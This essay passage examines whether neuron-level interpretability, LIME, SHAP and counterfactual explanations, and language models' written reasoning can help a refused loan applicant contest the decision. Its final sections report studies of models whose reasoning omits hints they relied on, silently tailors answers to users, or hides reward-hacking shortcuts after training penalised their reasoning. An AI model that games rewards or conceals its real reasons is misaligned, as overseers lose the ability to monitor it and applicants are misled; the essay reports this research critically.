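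Attention remains difficult to interpret. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) described an attempt to replace every part of GPT-2, including attention, with sparse features. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

Another tool, the J-lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a version in *Circuits Updates* that finds these concepts more reliably, and released the code. They asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

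Other researchers doubted that the second network was necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a computation traced through ordinary neurons can involve as few parts as one traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. Their method traces outputs through the original network's neurons, so there is no imitation that might reach the same output by a different route.

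In October 2026, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread their own evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Under the earlier interpretation, later neurons would recombine those signals to recover the car, but Cammarata now says that none of them do.

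The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Activations can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

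Better tools and a broader view of what counts as one job each explain part of the difference. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop during training would see one job that had grown, but might call it a mixture if they saw only the final list of texts it detected. Cammarata says the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes, and regards it as a rough indication.

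In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output.

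This finding is compatible with Cammarata's but doesn't confirm the 90%, because a neuron could have two unrelated functions that it never performs at the same time. The finding would also help the applicant less than it seems to. If a neuron in the lending network added "unsteady income" for either parental leave or gambling, it would count as clean by this measure, but the applicant could not tell from its contribution alone which of the two had activated it.

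Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how well short descriptions of neurons predict their activity. AI agents wrote descriptions for neurons in an open model with 35 billion parameters, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description like "about employment" could pass it without distinguishing parental leave from sick leave. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They agree that some neurons mix concepts.

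### The replies

Some replies partly supported the new view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress concepts (superposition) in the running total that layers pass to one another, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

The most informative objection is about the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues found that their model predicted text almost as well when they switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same tolerance for lost performance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because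 the largest model has many more neurons.

Reading the 286,000 neuron labels for a single token would take more than three days at one label per second. Reading that model's 27 billion parameters at the same speed would take about 856 years, so an account based on neurons is far shorter, but still long. A graph of one output can be much smaller, because it includes only the neurons that influenced that output. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure and plans to do so next.

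testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results hold for their closed models, though some of them probably do. The post also recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label based on ordinary text may fail in an unusual case, and people often contest decisions because their case is unusual.

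The Anthropic team behind the 2025 graphs used to aim for a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring models from inside and investigating why a model did something unwanted. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. A bank should not plan on having a full understanding soon, though the team's change doesn't show that it is impossible.

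### What this could give the loan applicant

Suppose the bank's network is a language model that reads the whole file. An attribution graph of the refusal might run from "parental leave" to "long absence from work", then to "unsteady income", and finally to "refuse". This would supply the link between the leave and the refusal that nobody at the bank could state. An engineer could test this path by suppressing the features for parental leave, or replacing them with the features for military service, and checking whether the answer changed to "lend".

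The bank can learn much of this without looking inside the network. It could replace "parental leave" with "military service" in the file and run the network again, which takes seconds. It could also vary the time in the job across a few hundred copies of the file to see whether a career break counts against everyone or only against people who recently changed employer.

Looking inside the network is more useful when it has inferred something that the file does not mention. The word "Texas" appears in neither the Dallas prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a representation of Texas inside the network and showed that the answer depended on it. If the bank deleted the career break from the file and the network still refused, an expert could check whether the employment dates had activated features for parental leave. Because a network can represent a fact without using it, the expert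 would also have to suppress those features and see whether the decision changed.

Researchers have come closer to some of these tasks than to others.

| Task | Closest result | Model | Expert time | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding parts | Descriptions that predict when a neuron is active (Tigges and colleagues) | Open, 35 billion parameters | Little per neuron, since AI agents write the descriptions | Yes |
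| Explaining one output | Dallas, Texas, Austin (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Considerable, with much sorting by hand | Only on open models |
| Finding an improper influence | Hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model | Open models | Less, since an AI agent can help choose the neurons | Yes |
| Proving that an improper factor decided a real person's case | None of these studies attempted it | | | |

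In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied a model trained to have hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training, which helped an auditor find what the training had added. A bank that adapts an open model to lending would have both versions, so an auditor could make the same comparison. But the researchers had planted strong flaws. A slight tendency to mark down parents, learned from thousands of old loan files, could be much harder to spot.

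They also found that most methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it. Their tests were about cybersecurity, but the result is a reason for caution if a bank says it has trained its network to forget about parental leave.

An outside check needs the network's parameters. If the bank uses a supplier's closed model, even the bank's engineers may not have them. A court could perhaps obtain them under the EU procedure for trade secrets and appoint an expert. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training an imitation of the network can be expensive, so the expert would probably start with the network's neurons. The expert would have to finish before the applicant's time to appeal ran out.

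The expert's findings would help the applicant more than the bank. If the expert traced a path from parental leave to the refusal and confirmed it by suppressing that path in the original network, this would be strong evidence that the leave affected the decision, and easily enough to trigger a review. A graph without such a path would do little to show that the leave had no effect, because its influence could be in an error node, in the attention layers or under a wrong label.

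One graph also would not show how the bank treats other people. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active in all twelve. Parental leave might likewise activate different features in different applicants' files. To show that the network marks down parents in general, the applicant would still do better to compare the people the bank accepted with those it refused.

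## Whether attributions and counterfactuals help people contest a decision

A bank can also explain a refusal without looking inside its network. After the decision, it can run a separate program that changes the applicant's file in various ways and records how the output changes. This produces a post-hoc explanation, and it works on any model the bank can run, including a supplier's network whose parameters it has never seen. The two main kinds are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. The EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual could be enough of an explanation, but the applicant still has to be able to use it.

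### How the methods work

LIME, an attribution method from 2016, imitates the network for people who resemble the applicant. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the network on all of them, and fits a small scorecard to the results:

imitation = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the entries in a file. The program chooses b and the weights w to make the average of

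(network's output − imitation)²

over the altered copies as small as possible. The weights are the explanation. If income is in thousands of euros, a weight of 2 means that another €1,000 would raise the output by about 2 for people like the applicant.

SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program starts from the average output for all applicants and fills in this applicant's details one at a time. Each detail gets the change in output that occurs when the program fills it in. That change can depend on which details are already there, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

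attribution of an input = average over all orders of (output after filling it in − output before)

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. Four inputs can come in 24 orders, but 20 inputs can come in more than two quintillion, so programs usually estimate the average over orders.

Counterfactual search looks for an altered file x′ that

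makes distance(x, x′) as small as possible, while decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

The distance is a formula for how much two files differ, and someone has to choose it.

### One refusal, explained four ways

The scorecard is a good test of these methods because anyone can see how it works. Suppose the average applicant earns €36,000, has 4 years in the job, owes €6,000 and has 0.2 career breaks. The average score is then 72 + 20 − 18 − 2 = 72. Each item on the card counts separately, so the order makes no difference, and the SHAP attribution is

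points per unit × (applicant's value − average value)

For income, that is 2 × (32 − 36) = −8. LIME would simply recover the card's own weights.

| Item | Points on the card | LIME weight | SHAP attribution | Change that alone gives a score of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +64 | 2 per €1,000 | −8 | About €5,000 more |
| Time in the job | +10 | 5 per year | −10 | 2 more years |
| Debt | −24 | −3 per €1,000 | −6 | About €3,333 less |
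| Career break | −10 | −10 per break | −8 | No break |

The attributions add up as they should: 72 − 8 − 10 − 6 − 8 = 40.

But the item that counted most against the applicant is debt on the card, the career break in LIME, and time in the job in SHAP. None of these is a mistake. LIME measures the effect of one more unit, so its ranking depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in tens of thousands of euros, debt would have a weight of −30 and rank above the career break. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, so time in the job appears as −10 although the card awards 10 points for it.

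Without the career break, the applicant's score would have been 50, but the applicant could easily conclude from the −8 in the SHAP column that it would have been 48, which is still a refusal. The −8 compares one break with the average of 0.2, whereas having no break would give an attribution of +2, so removing the break adds 10 points. Correct attributions can therefore lead the applicant to believe that the parental leave made no difference, when it determined the outcome.

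Attributions also depend on the comparison group. If the bank compared the applicant only with people who had taken one career break, the attribution for the break would be zero, even though the card still deducts the 10 points.

The last column lists counterfactuals. The one about income helps with recourse, and the one about the career break gives grounds for contesting the decision. In a similar example from Górski, a 55-year-old applicant learns that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had been 50 or younger, and therefore that the model uses age.

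### When explanations shift or disagree

The scorecard is the easiest case for these methods. On the modified card, time in the job reduces the points lost for a break. Suppose two people otherwise match the applicant but have 2.9 and 3.1 years in the job. They score 53.5 and 55.5, so both get the loan. If LIME uses only files very close to theirs, it gives time in the job a weight of 15 for the first person and 5 for the second.

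SHAP has a different problem with the same card. Suppose it starts from a typical borrower with four years in the job and no career break. If it fills in the applicant's break first, the score doesn't change, because four years in the job cancel the deduction. If it fills in the applicant's two years in the job first, adding the break then lowers the score by 10 points. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes −5 to the break. It attributes the other −5 to time in the job, although the applicant would have reached 50 without the break.

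Leonelli considers instability a structural flaw in post-hoc explanations, because a simple approximation of a complicated function will change sharply between similar cases. Leonelli bases this argument on the design of the methods and earlier research, not on new measurements. The example with 2.9 and 3.1 years partly supports it, since the explanation changes greatly while the decision stays the same. But both weights are accurate, and the change reflects a real kink in the card. LIME's explanations can also vary for a worse reason, because it picks its altered copies at random. A bank can reduce that variation by using more copies.

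Leonelli also objects that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a serious problem for an applicant who builds a case on a weight of −10, because the bank can answer that the weight came from the approximation. Counterfactuals don't have this problem, because if the bank deletes the career break, runs the network and gets "lend", that result comes from the network itself.

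Researchers have tried to work out which of these methods the law would accept. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements from data protection law, the fiduciary duties of people who manage others' affairs, and product liability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how faithful, robust and complex their explanations are, and by which of these properties the AI Act seems to require. But according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. The review assessed research papers, so a particular explanation might still help a particular applicant.

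### What an odd explanation proves

Sometimes an explanation makes a decision look plainly wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a decision tree with many branches on a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, then looked for the rejected applicant closest to acceptance. The tree had refused this person a loan of 1,344 marks but would have granted one of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money made approval more likely. Most people would expect the opposite, so the applicant might take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

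If two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, one of the tree's decisions is wrong, but the wrong one could be the acceptance at 1,382.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model. Each person has one number, their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend if it is above 0.5. The model doubles every number below 0.5. It estimates 0.40 for someone at 0.20, who is refused, and 0.52 for someone at 0.26, who gets a loan. The person at 0.20 can point to a very similar borrower who got a loan, but the bank should have refused them both.

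A LIME weight with the wrong sign proves even less. If LIME's imitation is close enough to the model, the wrong sign means that the model's estimates must be off for some people like the applicant, but all the decisions about those people could still be right. Anchors, a related method, looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same decision, such as "a loan of more than 31 months and little in the current account means a refusal". If this rule conflicts with a sound rule for accepting people, the conflict shows an error only if enough people fit both rules, and the error may concern someone other than the applicant.

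People's expectations can also be wrong. A bank may lend to someone who is 18 and refuse an otherwise identical person who is 17, because a 17-year-old may not be able to sign the contract. And errors are common among applicants similar to any given applicant. The decision tree classified 68% of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%.

The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues cover LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, each combined with one kind of common-sense expectation. For SHAP, they only discuss a variant, in a footnote. They argue that it could not even reliably reveal an error nearby, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant. SmarterArticles describes the result more broadly, as showing that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision about them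 was wrong.

More importantly for the loan case, they look only at prediction errors and deliberately leave out ethical grounds such as discrimination. The applicant's best argument is that the bank should not count parental leave, whether or not the network predicted repayment correctly. To make that argument, the applicant needs to know that the leave changed the decision, which a counterfactual can establish.

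### Discrimination, poor generalisation and plain errors

Huang and Grote ask in which cases a counterfactual would help someone contest a wrong decision.

They find counterfactuals most useful against discrimination. If a company would have interviewed a candidate had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that may be enough for him to demand a review. Often, though, a candidate needs more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who scored "red" on a personality test when applying for service jobs, could use the fact that a better score would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported this, but another candidate with the same score and counterfactual might not.

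A counterfactual about one person doesn't show that the company treats a whole group worse.

The second kind of failure happens when a generally accurate model has learned a pattern that doesn't fit the person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has a good argument that he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

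The counterfactual helps him only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own illness. The hospital could instead have told him that he would have been at low risk if he were ten years younger, which would have been just as true but of no use to him. To pick the helpful counterfactual in advance, the hospital would have to know where its model goes wrong, in which case it would probably have fixed the model.

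Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. Aisha's bank refused her a mortgage because of her debts. If the bank told her that it approves people with a debt-to-income ratio below 40%, and she knew that hers was 30%, she would notice a problem. But the bank might instead tell her that she would have been approved with more savings, so checking her file is more reliable.

The program might calculate the ratio incorrectly from the right figures, which is another of the errors Huang and Grote mention. Checking the file wouldn't reveal this, because every entry would be correct. Aisha would need the counterfactual, or at least the calculated ratio, to notice the mistake.

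### How a bank can give the convenient answer

Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Each of the four single changes would have got the applicant the loan, and so would infinitely many combinations of changes, such as €2,500 more income and one more year in the job.

A bank that wants to avoid trouble can therefore choose a counterfactual that is true and harmless. If it mentions only income, the applicant goes away and tries to earn more. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who propose giving the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think people need more than this to contest a decision. Someone who would have got a job as a member of another race should be able to object, even if race was not the main reason the company rejected them.

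This can happen even if the bank acts in good faith. Most searches return the smallest change, so somebody has to define "smallest" for things as different as euros and career breaks. Freiesleben and colleagues used a common solution, which is to divide each change by the item's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people. Suppose the standard deviations are €10,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and €4,000 for debt. If a fifth of applicants have one career break and the rest have none, the standard deviation for career breaks is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

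| Change | Size in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| €5,000 more income | 0.5 |
| €3,333 less debt | 0.83 |
| 2 more years in the job | 1 |
| No career break | 2.5 |

The search would report the income and the bank would never see the career break, even though it alone of the four gives the applicant a ground for contesting the refusal. The problem extends beyond this example because an item that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so changing it always counts as a change of at least 2 standard deviations. The change appears larger when the characteristic is rarer, so if only 2% of applicants had taken a career break, removing it would count as about 7 standard deviations. A search designed to be neutral can systematically overlook the characteristics of minorities.

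For this reason, Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on a counterfactual even if it isn't the smallest change. In their example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. The second fact should count however the company measures the size of a change. Under their general rule, the characteristic must be one that the company may not use, and the effect must be robust enough to justify a review.

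A company might reject someone who would have got an interview only as a white man, and not as a white woman or a man of another race. To rule out discrimination, the company therefore has to test every combination of changes to the applicant's characteristics. The number of tests grows quickly, from 7 for three yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 for ten.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

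Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the changes themselves and run the model a limited number of times. The loan applicant could use one query to remove the career break, another to replace parental leave with military service, and a third to remove the break and also close the gap between the employment dates. A bank that selects its own explanation has little reason to test these changes.

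The limit protects the model and the people whose data trained it, because someone with enough answers can copy a model or infer private information from it. The loan scorecard has five numbers (four weights and the cut-off). If each query returned a score, the applicant could work out all four weights from their own score and four queries that each change one item. A handful of queries would reveal very little about a network with billions of parameters. One person's queries therefore threaten the secrecy of a simple model more than that of a large one, although many applicants could pool their answers.

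People who get only a few queries could test their strongest suspicion first or spread the queries over unrelated parts of the file, but many won't know what to suspect. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows their own life well but doesn't know which parts of it matter to the doctor. They propose that caseworkers help people choose their queries, as Vredenburgh also suggested, and that institutions publish which inputs affect the model's output most on average.

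All this costs money, and people who learn how a model works can game it, which is easiest for those who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. They originally chose counterfactuals partly because these seemed cheap and easy to understand, but their final method needs several queries and a trained adviser. I think the expense is justified for a mortgage or a benefit claim, but not for a phone contract.

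Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend allowing people a limited number of queries, mainly so that they can show that correcting their file would have changed the result. They add two kinds of evidence that could support reversing a decision even without an explanation.

Disagreement between equally accurate models is a good reason to review a decision. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and networks that differ only in these choices can reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 20 equally accurate networks, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 would lend. Whichever decision is right, at least 7 of the networks are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since most of the networks reach the same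 decision. A bank is also unlikely to train a very large network 20 times just to check for disagreement.

The other is relevant information that the model did not use. A student whose essay a program flags as cheating can show earlier drafts. The loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. In practice, the bank has no model that includes the contract, so the two sides have to negotiate, as they would have without a network.

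### Whether explanations lead people to object or to accept

These arguments concern what an explanation could logically support, not what people do when they receive one. The lawyers in Górski's studies were unsure how to interpret highlighted passages, although they are better trained for this than most applicants. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which examines how legal scholars see such methods, treats comprehensibility as a precondition for using one's rights, so an explanation that people cannot follow might fail legally as well as practically.

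In a 2026 experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports the results.

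| | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations made people more trusting and less inclined to appeal. Their average intention to appeal still stayed above the scale's midpoint, and because the case was imaginary, they had nothing to lose by accepting the ruling.

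Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations help people understand how AI works and signal that the court respects them. In the reported results, respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which supports his second claim. The results include no test of whether participants understood the explanation or could tell a good ruling from a bad one.

I would therefore call the effect acquiescence rather than understanding, at least until someone tests the difference. It may be harmless if the ruling was correct, since a person who feels respected and doesn't appeal saves everyone time, but if the ruling was wrong, the explanation has helped leave the error uncorrected.

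In the loan case, explanations could help or hurt applicants, depending on how much they raise the success rate of appeals. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people. Without explanations, 50 of them appeal and a fifth of the appeals succeed, so 10 people get their loans. With explanations, only 40 appeal. If the explanations merely reassure people, a fifth of the appeals still succeed and only 8 people get their loans. The success rate would have to rise to 25% to make up for the lost appeals. If the explanations point to the parental leave and half the appeals succeed, 20 people get their loans.

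An experiment could test whether explanations help people decide when to appeal by giving some participants a decision with a mistake that the explanation reveals, and others a sound decision. If people understood their explanations, appeals would rise in the first group and fall in the second. If appeals fell equally in both, the explanations would only be making people more willing to accept a refusal.

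## Whether stated reasons are the real ones, in models and in people

If the bank's network is a language model, it can write the refusal letter itself, with reasons. On request, it could write an equally fluent letter explaining why the bank had said yes. The refusal letter is therefore evidence of the real reasons only if this model's stated reasons usually match what drove its decisions, which someone has to test.

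### How researchers test stated reasons

Researchers change one fact in the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the written reasoning mentions that fact. Suppose a model refuses a loan but approves it once the bank removes a period of parental leave from the application. If the reasoning behind the refusal discusses only debt and time in the job, it omits a fact that changed the decision.

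In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models by adding hints to exam questions, and their results became the usual point of comparison. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If it switches to that wrong answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
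4. Another model reads the written reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Young reports that Chen and colleagues measured how often models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used to reach an answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They also found that when training taught models to exploit such hints for a better score, the reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

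The newer models did better, at 69.7% overall, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal.

| What the hint claimed | Faithfulness rate |
| --- | --- |
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
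| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

Models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules, and least likely to mention pressure to agree with an expert or with themselves. A loan file can contain similar pressure, such as a note that an employee has already recommended refusal.

The percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the gap. On the same answers from Qwen3.5-27B, a method that began by searching for keywords produced a rate of 98.9%, while the judging model produced 68.3%. A bank's claim that its model is "90% faithful" would therefore mean little without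 a description of the test. But neither method found a model that always acknowledged the hints.

An applicant would probably see even less than these figures suggest, because a bank is likely to send the final letter without the reasoning that came before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone reviewing a refusal should therefore ask for the written reasoning as well as the letter.

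Models also give unfaithful reasons when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models would give the same answer to logically opposite yes/no questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. This happened in up to 13% of cases, though far less often in models trained to reason at length.

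### When the fact is buried in a file

In the hint tests, the important fact is in the question itself. A lending model would more likely retrieve the applicant's file from a database, and might have to infer the parental leave from payslips or dates.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose in their reasoning that they are tailoring an answer to a user's opinions. Their 15 open-weight models included large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model signs of a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, and then asked it for a judgement, for instance on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Some signs stated the opinion outright, while others, such as emails and browsing history, left the model to infer it. A passing mention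 did not count as disclosure, because the reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer.

Their main measure was the share of all answers that followed the user's opinion without disclosing it:

silent influence = share that follow the opinion × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If half of a model's answers follow the user's opinion and 60% of those disclose it, the rate of silent influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. A model that seldom follows the user's opinion can have a low rate even if it almost never discloses when it does.

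All 15 models disclosed the influence less often when the opinion came through a tool and when they had to infer it. Silent influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the opinion came through a tool than when it was in the user's own message. This suggests that a lending model could be least open about facts it has to infer from a retrieved file. But the experiment was about flattering a user's opinions, so it is only indirect evidence of how models treat facts about an applicant.

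Instructions did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because silent influence rose for user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

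Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also read the transcripts and looked for tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Also showing it the written reasoning raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the opinion was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the opinion came from a tool.

### The same test on loan applications

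In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to lending. A language model read some of 2,500 invented loan applications and proposed facts that might sway a decision. For each fact, a program wrote two versions of an application, one emphasising the fact and one removing it, and seven models from 2025 decided on both.

In one pair, the versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem when refusing and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving. It cited religion in neither case. Someone who read only the refusal would have seen an ordinary financial reason and had no cause for suspicion.

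A single pair of applications proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same file by chance. The researchers therefore counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. If religion made no difference, the flips should favour each version about equally often. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals in 2,500 applications. When the decision flipped, the model's reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time.

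The table shows the other main effects in lending that models seldom or never cited.

| Applicants approved more often | Difference in percentage points | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1.7 to 2.8 | Five of the seven |
| People with good English | 2.1 to 4.8 | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| People who wrote formally | 3.3 to 4.4 | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Members of ethnic minorities | 6.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

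The effects are small, and most applicants would have got the same answer either way. Where sex, ethnicity or religion influenced the models, women and minorities were favoured, so a hidden factor does not necessarily disadvantage the groups that usually face discrimination, though its influence could still be unlawful. Arcuschin and colleagues leave others to decide which of these factors are improper, and formal writing is probably the least clear case.

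Grok 4.1 Fast's results show a weakness in tests that check only whether a model mentions a factor. It brought up demographic facts far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted that as citing the factor, but a factor the model calls irrelevant could still have influenced its decision. An applicant who reads "we gave no weight to your parental leave" would still need to know whether the decision changes when the bank takes the leave out of the file.

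The method can also miss preferences. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their program detected 85% of the planted preferences. It can test only the facts that the proposing model suggests, so it might miss a preference about parental leave.

Written reasoning may be least reliable for decisions such as loan refusals. A model can probably refuse a loan without writing anything first, so its written reasoning need not include the real reason. Some researchers think that a model working on a hard enough problem needs the steps it writes, so at least part of the real computation must appear in them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary steps can omit some of what determined the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their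 written reasoning as they grow more capable.

### What happened when training penalised the wrong reasons

A bank that found "parental leave" in its model's reasoning might want to train the model until the phrase disappeared. An accident at Google shows how that could go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

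*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

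If the 26% reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start the run would have looked like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On that assumption, the language changed much more than the behaviour did. Unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only 10%.

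In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose a regulator scores a bank's loan refusal letters by how acceptable the stated reasons are, and the bank trains its model to score well. The model can improve its score either by no longer counting parental leave in its decisions or by no longer mentioning it in the letters. Both changes raise the score equally, so training does not favor the first, which is the one that would help applicants.

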